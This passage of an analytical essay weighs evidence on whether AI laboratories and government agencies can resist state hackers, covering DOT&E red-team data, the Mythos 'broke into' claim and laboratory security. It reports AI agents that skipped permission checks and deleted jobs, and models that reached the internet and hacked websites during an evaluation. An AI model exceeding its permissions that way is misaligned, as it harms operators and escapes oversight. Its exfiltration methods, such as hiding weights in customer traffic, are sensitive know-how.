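| Type of event | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
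|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises with simulated attacks | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Long red-team campaigns | Not listed separately | 8 | 6 |
| Attempts at physical entry | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Cooperative checks and discussion exercises | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Tests of America's own offensive methods | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Other | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 50 | 78 | 72 |

Only the first three rows clearly involve someone playing an attacker against a real defence. They account for 31 of the 72 events in 2025, or 43%, so a success rate calculated from all 72 would be meaningless.

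DOT&E does not publish a success rate for the 31 either, but it describes the pattern of results. In 2023, most of the commands and services it assessed had effective outer defences, but defences against intruders who got past them were often lacking. At several commands, defenders stopped more red teams than before. Red teams that got inside "were generally successful", at the expense of the mission.

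This seems to contradict Rob Joyce, the NSA hacking chief, who said his teams would eventually get into a network but could be stuck once there. But Joyce was describing well-run networks, and many of the Pentagon's had poor internal monitoring. In 2024 some areas, including weapons systems and critical infrastructure, had no sensors, and many defenders did not know how to adjust their new tools to raise the right alerts. The two accounts suggest that whether an intrusion becomes a breach depends on an organization's internal defences.

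The 2024 account repeats the 2023 findings on stopped and successful red teams almost word for word. The pattern may well have held for a second year, but citing both reports as separate confirmations probably counts the same evidence twice.

DOT&E has drawn a broader conclusion than the tests support. In its account of fiscal year 2022, it wrote that years of its own work had borne out the assumption that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. A red team's success shows that someone could get in, not that a foreign state has done so.

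Older results were worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised an earlier DOT&E report in which each of 16 exercises had at least one mission at high risk from even the least experienced attackers. That is alarming, but a single high-risk mission was enough for an exercise to count. If each exercise covered ten missions and each mission had an independent 30% chance of being at high risk, there would be about a 63% chance that all 16 exercises included at least one, even though 70% of missions would not be at high risk.

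Most of these tests, like the Defense Science Board's examples, measure whether a command can keep operating, not whether a spy could copy a guarded file. An assessment that DOT&E finished in 2025 is more relevant to theft. Over several years, it examined the Air Force's research and development work at one complex of sites, under the peacetime conditions in which spies usually operate. DOT&E found ways in which data was exposed and worked with the Air Force to fix them, but it did not describe the data or say whether testers had managed to take any.

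Published results from civilian tests follow a similar pattern. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs red teams and publishes some of their findings. GBHackers, a trade site, summarised one case in which the team got around the software that monitors individual computers and moved across the organisation's networks, though the organisation limited some of the damage. CISA publishes such reports to teach other defenders, so it has reason to choose tests in which something instructive went wrong. The reports are therefore useful for learning how defences fail, but less useful for estimating how often they fail.

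### Better defences or weaker testers?

In 2025 DOT&E reported that red teams were finding it harder to "gain and retain access". This may partly reflect weaker red teams, because DOT&E wrote in both 2023 and 2024 that they were short of staff and had lost many of their most experienced operators, who could earn more in private companies. If the testers had stayed equally good, the 2025 finding would be direct evidence that a well-funded organization can make itself harder to break into.

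Suppose experienced testers get into 80% of networks and junior testers into 30%. If 60% of the testers are experienced, the force will succeed 60% of the time. If departures cut the experienced share to 30%, the success rate falls to 45%, although no network has become safer.

Defenders may also have learned to recognise these particular testers. DOT&E said that every assessment ends with recommendations, and that commands almost always do better in the next one. Some of that improvement would help against any attacker, but some would help only against a red team that reuses its tools. A command that learns to recognise the testers' servers, for example, may be no better at recognising Russia's. In 2024 a DOT&E working group was testing ways to address "a major concern" about how easily defenders could detect the red teams' infrastructure.

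At least some defenders did improve. In a 2025 exercise, DOT&E observed that the command responsible for nuclear forces had become measurably better at combining data from sensors on several networks.

Defenders also have to improve faster than the attackers they are worried about. In an earlier report described by MeriTalk, DOT&E had already found that red teams were having more difficulty, but it judged that foreign adversaries were improving at least as quickly as the defenders. If that remains true, red teams could do worse every year while a top-tier state does just as well as before.

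### How a test differs from a state's operation

A red team's success rate can be higher or lower than a top-tier state's would be against the same network. The table shows whether each difference between them raises or lowers an estimate of the state's chances.

| Feature of the test | Estimate of the state's chances |
|---|---|
| Testers start with access that someone gave them | Too high |
| The network's owner helps the testers | Too high |
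| The test lasts a week or two | Too low |
| Testers cannot bribe staff or tamper with suppliers | Too low |
| Defenders know that a test is coming | Too low |
| Testers do not know the state's best methods | Too low |
| Commanders forbid damaging actions | Too low for sabotage, about right for theft |
| Only some results are published | Unclear |

A red team's success rate depends heavily on whether it starts inside the network. Suppose a team gets through the outer defences 40% of the time and, once inside, reaches its objective 80% of the time. It would succeed in 32% of tests that start outside and 80% of tests that start inside. A reported success rate of 80% could describe either a weak network or a fairly strong one whose owner had let the testers in.

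In DOT&E's long campaigns, red teams pass the access they have gained to the teams that attack during exercises. An exercise team may therefore start inside the network because colleagues had already broken in. Treating that access as if it had been granted would understate what the testers achieved.

Some of the entries that push the estimate down come from DOT&E's accounts. In 2025 commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact effects that would not disrupt training. DOT&E also found that Navy ships were reporting more incidents when red teams attacked them, and credited an on-board defence team and a set of responses that the defenders circulated before each assessment. This suggests that the same ships would report fewer incidents in an ordinary week. Most assessment teams also cannot see enough of the classified intelligence on foreign states' methods to imitate those methods fully.

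Testers can imitate some methods other than hacking. The nine physical-entry missions of 2025 found weaknesses at multiple facilities that would have let an intruder in the building get into the network. But testers could not have imitated slower methods, such as spending three years befriending an administrator with gambling debts.

Suppose a red team has a 30% chance of getting into a network in two weeks. If each further two weeks gave it another, independent 30% chance, it would have a 99% chance of getting in within six months (1 − 0.7¹³). But the team might instead be able to get into three networks in ten within two weeks and never get into the other seven. Its chance after six months would then still be 30%.

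DOT&E leans towards the first view, writing that a persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". Its long campaigns, one of which lasted about six months and involved three red teams, are the right experiment for settling this, but their results are classified.

The effect of classification on the published findings is hard to judge, because DOT&E has reasons to stress both the danger and the progress. It has asked for more resources for red teams every year, and it also wants to show that its recommendations work.

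Most of the factors in the table make a red team weaker than a top-tier state. If a red team starts outside and takes a guarded asset, that is therefore strong evidence that such a state could take it too, while a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the network would keep the state out.

### The claim that Mythos "broke into" classified systems

In June 2026 many people shared what seemed to be a spectacular test result. Mythos is an AI model made by Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations, including US intelligence agencies, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The claim changed as it passed from one person to the next:

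| Date | Source | Version |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, to Senator Mark Warner | Known only from Warner's account |
| 11 June | Warner, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing | Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours" |
| 14 June | *The Economist* | The quotation, without caveats |
| About 20–21 June | Social media | The NSA has confirmed a breach |
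| 21 June | A headline on the news app Inshorts | Mythos broke into "all" of the NSA's classified systems |
| 21 June | Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article | It would be a mistake to read the quotation literally |
| 23 June | An unnamed US official | Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours, in an authorized test |

Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he is in a position to hear about such a test. He mentioned it briefly while arguing that the government should require companies to have their most advanced models tested before release. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes how social media users then took the quotation out of context. *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026) drops "almost" from its headline but keeps it in the text. Warner had said "our classified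 systems", which could mean those of the whole government, but in the retellings they became the NSA's.

The official's account comes from the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran the test together, and the model found vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

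Journalists then distorted the corrections too. Joshi had written that the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions, which reads like an informed guess. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented this as fact. It also dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing, which made the test seem to explain the government's order on 12 June restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems. This combines Warner's "almost all" with the official's "found vulnerabilities", but the Associated Press did not report the official giving any proportion.

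The official's correction was only that finding flaws in hours did not imply exploiting them in hours. The testers may still have exploited some of them quickly, or all of them a week later. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) concluded that there was no claim that any real system had been compromised, but Warner's sentence, taken at face value, is such a claim.

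Neither account is clearly more reliable. Warner gave his name but was repeating what someone else had told him. The official may have known the test better but may also have wanted to make it sound less embarrassing, and we can't check either possibility because the official is anonymous. Nobody has published how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with or what they did by hand.

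### What survives as evidence

Both accounts imply that testers using Mythos found vulnerabilities in some classified US systems within hours, since hacking into a system requires finding a weakness in it.

A report that testers found a flaw in a system is much weaker evidence about its defences than the viral version, which said they broke in. As an invented example, suppose testers with a powerful tool examine 100 well-defended systems and 100 badly defended ones. Because nearly all large systems have flaws, they might find one within hours in 80 of the good systems and 95 of the bad ones. Learning that they found a flaw in a particular system would then raise the chance that it is badly defended only from 50% to 54%. If they could break into five of the good systems and 60 of the bad ones in the same time, learning that they had broken in would raise that chance from 50% to 92%.

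Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos recently published flaws in the Firefox browser and in the kernel, or core, of Windows. The model crashed Windows with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and built eight working exploits, the first within 31 minutes and the slowest in about 5.7 hours. If each exploit used a different flaw, the model turned 38% of the 21 flaws into something an intruder could use. This makes "not necessarily exploited within hours" less reassuring, although the software's makers had already identified and fixed these flaws, which gave the model a large head start.

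The classified test probably also skipped the hardest step for a foreign state, getting onto the network. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, and The Next Web reported that the agencies ran Mythos against their own. If the testers were already connected to those networks, the result doesn't show whether an outsider could have reached them. A state could look for flaws without access to the network by getting copies of its software and searching them at home, but it would still have to get the attack inside.

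The test has clearer implications for other tests than for the claim that no organization can keep out a top-tier state. Suppose a red team needs three days to get through each layer of a defence. In a two-week test it gets through four layers before time runs out, so a network with eight layers passes. If an AI model cuts the three days to three hours, the same team could get through all eight in a day. Organizations that passed a short test before such models existed may therefore have passed only because the testers were slow.

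Defenders can use the same tools before attackers do. TechRadar reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, dealt with more than 400 security bugs in April 2026 with Mythos's help. An organization benefits only once it installs the fixes.

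## How AI laboratories differ from the government agencies that were breached

People who apply the claim to AI companies usually argue that if states could get into the Pentagon's classified networks, a company only a few years old cannot hope to protect its model weights. This analogy is only as good as the resemblance between the two targets. The table compares them on eight points, and the last column gives a separate judgment on each.

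| Point | Breached agencies | AI laboratory | A laboratory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the asset | Documents, often a few gigabytes | Weights of a terabyte or more, but also ideas that fit on a page | Harder to rob of weights, easier to rob of ideas |
| Number of copies | Files spread across offices and contractors | A few if the model stays inside, many if customers use it | Harder to rob only if it limits copies |
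| Customers online | None on classified networks | Millions, for models on sale | Easier to rob |
| Age of systems | Often old and badly maintained | Mostly new, but changing quickly | Somewhat harder to rob |
| Vetting of staff | Government clearances | A company's own checks | Easier to rob |
| Suppliers | Contractors and software firms | Those, plus cloud companies that hold the weights | Easier to rob |
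| Help from intelligence services | Routine | Occasional | Easier to rob |
| Is one theft enough? | Seldom, since spies want next month's documents too | Usually | Easier to rob |

The rows of the table can't be added up because some matter much more than others. The size of the model weights might protect a laboratory better than anything else in the table if the laboratory keeps its best model offline, but might hardly help if the laboratory doesn't limit what leaves its network.

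### Copies, customers and old machines

Government secrets tend to spread because many people have to read them. The Joint Strike Fighter designs that hackers took in 2007, for example, were on contractors' networks. Nobody has to read model weights, since researchers and customers use the model through software, so a laboratory can keep the weights on a few closely guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with ideas, which are in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

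Selling a model undoes much of this advantage, because the model then runs in more places and a thief can pick the worst defended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and directly from Anthropic. A version of Claude for national security work ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor its use.

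Customer access can also put a restricted model within a thief's reach. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Fable 5, its general-release model, has identical weights. The two models differ in their classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, so someone who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

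Laboratories also have models they do not sell. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic revealed in August that it had a "Model 2" for internal use only. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A model without customers could run on a network with no outside connections, as the SL5 standard proposes, so a laboratory's most valuable model may also be its easiest to protect. But staff would still have to use it, and isolating it would slow them down.

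AI laboratories have the advantage of newer systems. The Defense Science Board blamed some of the Pentagon's weakness on neglected upkeep, and in 2024 the Pentagon's testers still found areas with no sensors. Anthropic's February list of controls includes hardware security keys, a ban on any software it has not approved, and hourly re-authentication for its most privileged cloud accounts. These are easier to impose on a young company than on an armed force with decades of accumulated equipment. But Anthropic expected defence to get harder as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies, according to ai.rud.is's summary of the August edition of its risk report.

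### Staff and AI agents

The government investigates people before giving them security clearances. Edward Snowden had a clearance and still left with NSA files, so vetting reduces the danger from insiders but does not remove it. A company has less power to look into someone's finances, foreign contacts and past, and the SL5 standard expresses uncertainty about whether a private company could vet people well enough without official help.

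Anthropic does not claim that its current protections would stop a determined insider. Its February report puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope and defines them as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) records that before May 2025 the company had explicitly excluded only a narrower group, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

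The size of that group strongly affects a state's chance of recruiting someone in it. Suppose a state has a one in 1,000 chance of recruiting any given person in a year, independently of the others. If 100 people have access to the weights, the chance of recruiting at least one that year is about 10%. If 2,500 people have access, it is about 92%. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to weights, so one recruit should not be enough, although a recruit can ask an unsuspecting colleague for approval.

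Laboratories also have AI agents working on sensitive systems, a kind of insider that the breached agencies mostly lacked. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of leftover instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of these deleted a large number of running jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

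An outside attacker who could send such an agent instructions would not have to bribe anyone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also treats weight security as part of the company's defence against misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways their makers would object to. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee's work on such clusters.

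### Suppliers and intelligence services

Agencies and laboratories both depend on other companies' software, which is how the SolarWinds intruders reached their victims. A laboratory usually depends on suppliers more directly, because a model sold through a cloud company runs on that company's machines. A weakness in the cloud company's staff, buildings or software can therefore expose the weights.

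Smaller suppliers can also expose a laboratory's models to unauthorized use. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the restricted model, without permission. They did not get the weights or any customer data, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

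An agency can expect warnings from its own government. In 2010 the NSA was able to block an email meant for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff because it had been watching the hackers who sent it. AI laboratories get such help less regularly, though OpenAI learned of the SweetSpecter phishing emails from an outside tip.

AI laboratories are trying to narrow this gap by hiring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the intelligence services. It also cites the chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on state espionage, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits from that view, but it is plausible given what the companies now hold.

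Former officials know how states operated when they left government, but they do not bring access to current intercepted messages. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the US National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves. Rosen argues that the government should share classified threat assessments and expert help with them.

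### When one theft is enough

A spy in a foreign ministry usually wants to stay, because last year's cables are little help in predicting next year's policy. The longer the spy stays, the more chances defenders have to notice. A thief who wants a model's weights needs only one complete copy and can then leave for good.

An AI laboratory also has fewer remedies after a breach than a government agency does. An agency can replace passwords, change codes and abandon plans. Companies can replace credentials too, as Cloudflare did with thousands of them after the theft at Okta. But a laboratory cannot make a stolen model stop working, and the thief can remove any safety training it had.

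Stolen weights lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, or three halvings, matching a model takes about an eighth of the original computing power, so having stolen it saves the thief less. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Because stolen weights lose value, a state has reason to come back for the next model, and a laboratory that loses one model still has something to protect.

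### How long it takes to copy the weights

The laboratories' main advantage is that weights are large. The time needed to copy a file over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

because a byte is eight bits. The table applies this to a model with 1 terabyte of weights and to some smaller thefts, at an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second and at a limit of 1 megabit per second. The Indian immigration data is an entry from i-Soon's leaked files.

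| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Indian immigration data | 95 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| A collection of office files | 20 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 1.9 days |
| A set of research notes | 1 megabyte | Under a hundredth of a second | 8 seconds |

A limit on how fast data can leave a network might stretch the theft of model weights to three months, but it would barely slow the theft of office files, which most of the spies in the public record were after. Past thefts of documents are therefore a poor guide to how easily a state could remove a terabyte of weights through a connection with a strict limit.

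The value of the extra time depends on the chance that someone notices the transfer. If defenders have a 5% chance of spotting it each day, independent of the other days, they will detect a 93-day transfer of the weights more than 99% of the time, and a 1.9-day transfer of the office files only about 9% of the time. The independence is doubtful. If the monitoring system can't recognise this kind of transfer at all, the extra days won't help defenders detect it.

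Anthropic already limits outgoing data and lists this limit first among its controls. It describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" but does not publish the transfer speed it allows.

Several things would shorten the 93 days or avoid them:

- **Compression.** Models often store each weight in 16 bits. A thief who rounds each one to 4 bits, at some cost in quality, has a quarter as much to copy and needs about 23 days.
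- **Several connections.** If the limit applies to each connection and not to the whole site, 20 connections bring the time down to less than five days.
- **Physical theft.** A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which an insider could carry out of the building.
- **Customer traffic.** Suppose a model sends customers a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes of legitimate traffic. A thief who hid the weights in it over 93 days would increase it by only 0.3%.

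The last of these shows why the size of the weights protects a model on sale much less than an internal one. A laboratory can limit a network that has no customers to 1 megabit per second, but at that speed it could send customers only about 2.7 billion tokens a day, about a quarter of a percent of the hypothetical trillion. It could instead limit only the machines that store the weights and exempt the text that customers receive, but then its engineers would have to be sure that only text could leave by that route.

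### Secrets that no limit would stop

Some of the information a state might want from a laboratory may be short enough to fit on a whiteboard. In their study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call one such asset "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make models better. If efficiency doubles every eight months, gaining two years of insights would help a rival who lacks them about as much as having eight times the computing power. That would be very valuable to a state that can't buy enough chips.

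The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Participating experts rated methods that rely on people, such as recruiting informants or exploiting careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. Even a lone amateur who could not rob a data centre can listen to a conference talk. The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. For the two highest levels, it also proposes shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures disrupt work more than guarding weights does, because researchers need to exchange ideas all day but rarely need to handle the weight files.

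The study points out that a laboratory might sensibly protect its weights and its insights to different levels. However, anyone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

AI models now produce small secrets too. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Instructions for a new attack on an encryption method might fill a few pages. Such secrets are as small and valuable as an intelligence agency's, but laboratories do not have the same clearances.

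A state, or a company it favours, can also copy some of a model's ability by buying access to the model, collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of skills such as coding and hacking. If each transcript is 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total half a gigabyte, and they leave the laboratory as ordinary replies to a customer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek, both its competitors, of copying its models.

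Distillation produces an imitation of a model, usually a weaker one, so it is not equivalent to stealing the weights. But while it works, a state has less reason to risk an expensive break-in. In the August report, Anthropic expected that closing off distillation and other routes would make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A laboratory that defends its service well may therefore face more serious attempts to break into its servers.

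### What the laboratories say about their own security

The best evidence on whether a laboratory could stop a top-tier state comes from a laboratory that says it could not promise to. Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), its own scale of precautions, and applies ASL-3 to its strongest ones. In February Anthropic described ASL-3 as strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, and then listed the exceptions:

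- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new attack methods or compromised insiders
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- sophisticated insiders

It wrote that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The August edition kept the same limits. Faisal reports that Anthropic called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 not good enough, and said that no developer of leading models meets the higher standard. The second statement is weaker evidence than the first, because Anthropic knows its own defences but cannot inspect its competitors' networks.

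A company seldom gains by admitting that a foreign state might steal from it, which makes the admission more believable. But Anthropic has a motive to make it, because it argues for industry-wide security rules and an admission that covers the whole industry supports that case. "Out of scope" means only that Anthropic does not claim its defences would stop a state, and the ten controls it lists might still do so. Outsiders can judge this less well than the list suggests, because the August edition redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six.

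thezvi, a commentator who generally praised the August report for its openness, objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions when it had Model 2 to protect. thezvi's complaint is fair if the level is the same for both models. Anthropic could have put Model 2 on a more isolated network without changing the label, though it has not said so.

### The rating of SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. A system at SL3 should stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Rosen told the paper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the law should require the laboratories to do much more.

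Anthropic disputed how the reviews were described and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

The objection about access has some force. Reviewers outside a company can read what it publishes and talk to people who have worked there, but they can't check whether an alarm goes off when someone copies a file. Their rating could be too low if the company has protections it keeps quiet about, or too high if a control that seems sound as described has gaps, as Anthropic's monitoring did when the unlogged agents deleted the jobs.

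The rating and Anthropic's account agree about states. ASL-3 aims to stop most non-state attackers, which is close to what SL3 means. The rating may not be independent of Anthropic's account, because reviewers without inside access could have relied partly on what Anthropic had published. The rating is more informative about OpenAI, which has made no comparably detailed admission in the same reports.

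The illustrative attacker with an 80% chance of beating each layer of security would get through SL3's two layers 64% of the time and SL5's eight layers 17% of the time. Much of the difference between a laboratory today and the SL5 standard may therefore come from the number of separate layers an intruder must beat.

Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see. Mehta added that these steps could slow the development of models. Secrecy also slows work in a government department, but the department has no competitor who may release a better product next month. Commercial pressure is a reason to expect laboratories to be less secure than they could be.

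### An entry that did not reach the weights

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

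This is direct evidence for the version of the claim that concerns only getting in, because a small firm did in half a day what, according to the claim, a top-tier state can do. It is weak evidence about stealing the weights, because the researchers were in a different part of the company's systems and had good reasons to stop before trying for its most valuable asset. Whether they could have gone further is unknown.

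The intrusion may matter more for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such insights to appear in internal messages, among other places, so a thief who reads researchers' messages can learn valuable techniques without obtaining the weights. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much the agents reached. Anthropic says the agents took no source code, but that leaves open what ideas the messages contained.

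Cathedral's test, like all such announcements, is also subject to a selection effect, because a startup that had spent two weeks failing to get into a laboratory would have had much less to announce.

### What silence about stolen weights is worth

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen a leading AI laboratory's model weights. Such a theft could easily have stayed out of the public record, because it would involve only one victim and neither personal data laws nor California's reporting law would normally apply. The thief could also run the model inside an intelligence service, where outsiders would not see it.

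Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of how quickly a laboratory notices problems. thezvi points out that during one evaluation the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. The contractors who obtained an API key had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks before the company found out.

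The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a safeguard was off for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the safeguard also disabled the logging of whatever it would have caught. A thief who could switch off a monitoring system in the same way would leave a record that looked normal.

None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and Anthropic probably watches the weights more closely than contractors' chats. Its plans have included decoy files that look like weights and raise an alarm if anyone touches them. Still, in all three cases the problem lasted for some time before the company noticed, although nobody involved was an expert at hiding.

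Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory has a 30% chance of detecting the theft of its weights and an 80% chance of then recognising that a state did it, and that there is a 40% chance that someone then makes it public. The formula gives a *d* of about 10%. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a state had already stolen the weights should lower that to about 18% on hearing of no theft. If all three chances were 90%, *d* would be 73%, and hearing of no theft would be useful evidence, lowering the reader's estimate to about 6%.

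Anthropic's willingness to publish embarrassing failures is a reason to think it more likely than most victims to disclose a theft. But it chose which failures to describe, and it could not publish a theft that the government had classified. A laboratory also needs time to discover a theft. If its median detection time matched the 122 days for espionage victims in Mandiant's cases, a state's theft of the weights 90 days ago would have about a 60% chance of still being hidden. Counting thefts that nobody ever finds would raise that chance.

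### The audits due by the end of 2026

Outside auditors may soon be able to see more than RAND could. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them.

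Auditors with access to internal systems could answer Anthropic's objection to the SL3 rating. They could check how many people can request access to weights, how fast data can leave, and whether monitoring covers every employee. But a company could pass these checks and still be breached by a state with better methods than the auditors know about. The agreement is also voluntary, and the public will learn little if the results stay private.

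Amazon and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their cloud customers, are not among the six companies. An audit of only Anthropic's own staff and offices would miss some of the buildings where copies of Claude's weights are kept.

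## How far the record should move an estimate

A list of hardened organizations that top-tier states have breached should move a reader who is undecided about whether any such organization can keep one out. How far it should do so depends on how often the states tried, how the organizations were chosen, and the value of *d*. The calculations below take these in turn. Their inputs are invented unless a source is named, so the results illustrate the reasoning and do not measure any real state's chances.

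### A strong defence and many attempts

If a defender stops 95% of a state's operations and the state makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The state therefore has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once. The table gives this chance for other defenders.

| Share of operations stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
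| 80% | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

If the state made 50 attempts on each of 20 agencies that stop 95% of attempts, it would breach 18 or 19 of them, although about 950 of its 1,000 attempts would fail. If the agencies stopped only 80%, it would breach all 20. The weaker agencies would let in four times as many attempts, but the two lists of breached agencies would differ by only one or two names. A list of breached agencies is therefore compatible with a strong defence against any one attempt.

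Public sources rarely count both attempted and successful attacks, but they do for the US Department of Energy. USA Today obtained the department's incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. According to Iowa State University's account of the story, the department's offices and contractors reported 1,131 attacks in the 48 months to October 2014, of which 159 succeeded. The Washington Times (2015) put the success rate at 14% and reported that intruders gained full administrative control in 53 cases, or 4.7% of the attacks. Although the department stopped 86% of the reported attacks, an average of more than three a month succeeded.

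The 14% can't be read as a state's success rate because, according to Federal Times (2015), the department would not say who the attackers were. It also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed. If another 159 attacks had succeeded unnoticed, the rate would be 25%, though unnoticed failures would lower it.

The 92% in the example relies on the 50 attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) studied 41 organizations that used the same security provider. One had 149 confirmed intrusions, and the researchers note that some organizations go years without any. Even after they allowed for differences in size, internet traffic and rule-breaking by staff, the counts varied about three times as much as the standard model of independent events predicts. Most of these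 intrusions were presumably ordinary crime, but there is no obvious reason for a state's results to be more even.

Uneven defences change the answer a good deal. If half of the organizations stop 99% of operations and half stop 91%, the average is still 95%, but 50 attempts on each would breach about 69% of them, instead of the 92% expected if every organization stopped 95%. At the extreme, a state that always gets into one organization in 20 and never into the other 19 also has a 5% success rate, but it would never breach more than 5% of them, however many times it tried. An attacker that learns from each failure would do better than the simple calculation suggests.

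### Choosing cases by their outcome

Most breach lists include only organizations that somebody has breached. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they have the outcome under study. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives a clear example of how this can mislead researchers. Scholars noticed that the governments of five fast-growing economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, all kept tight control over workers and unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow.

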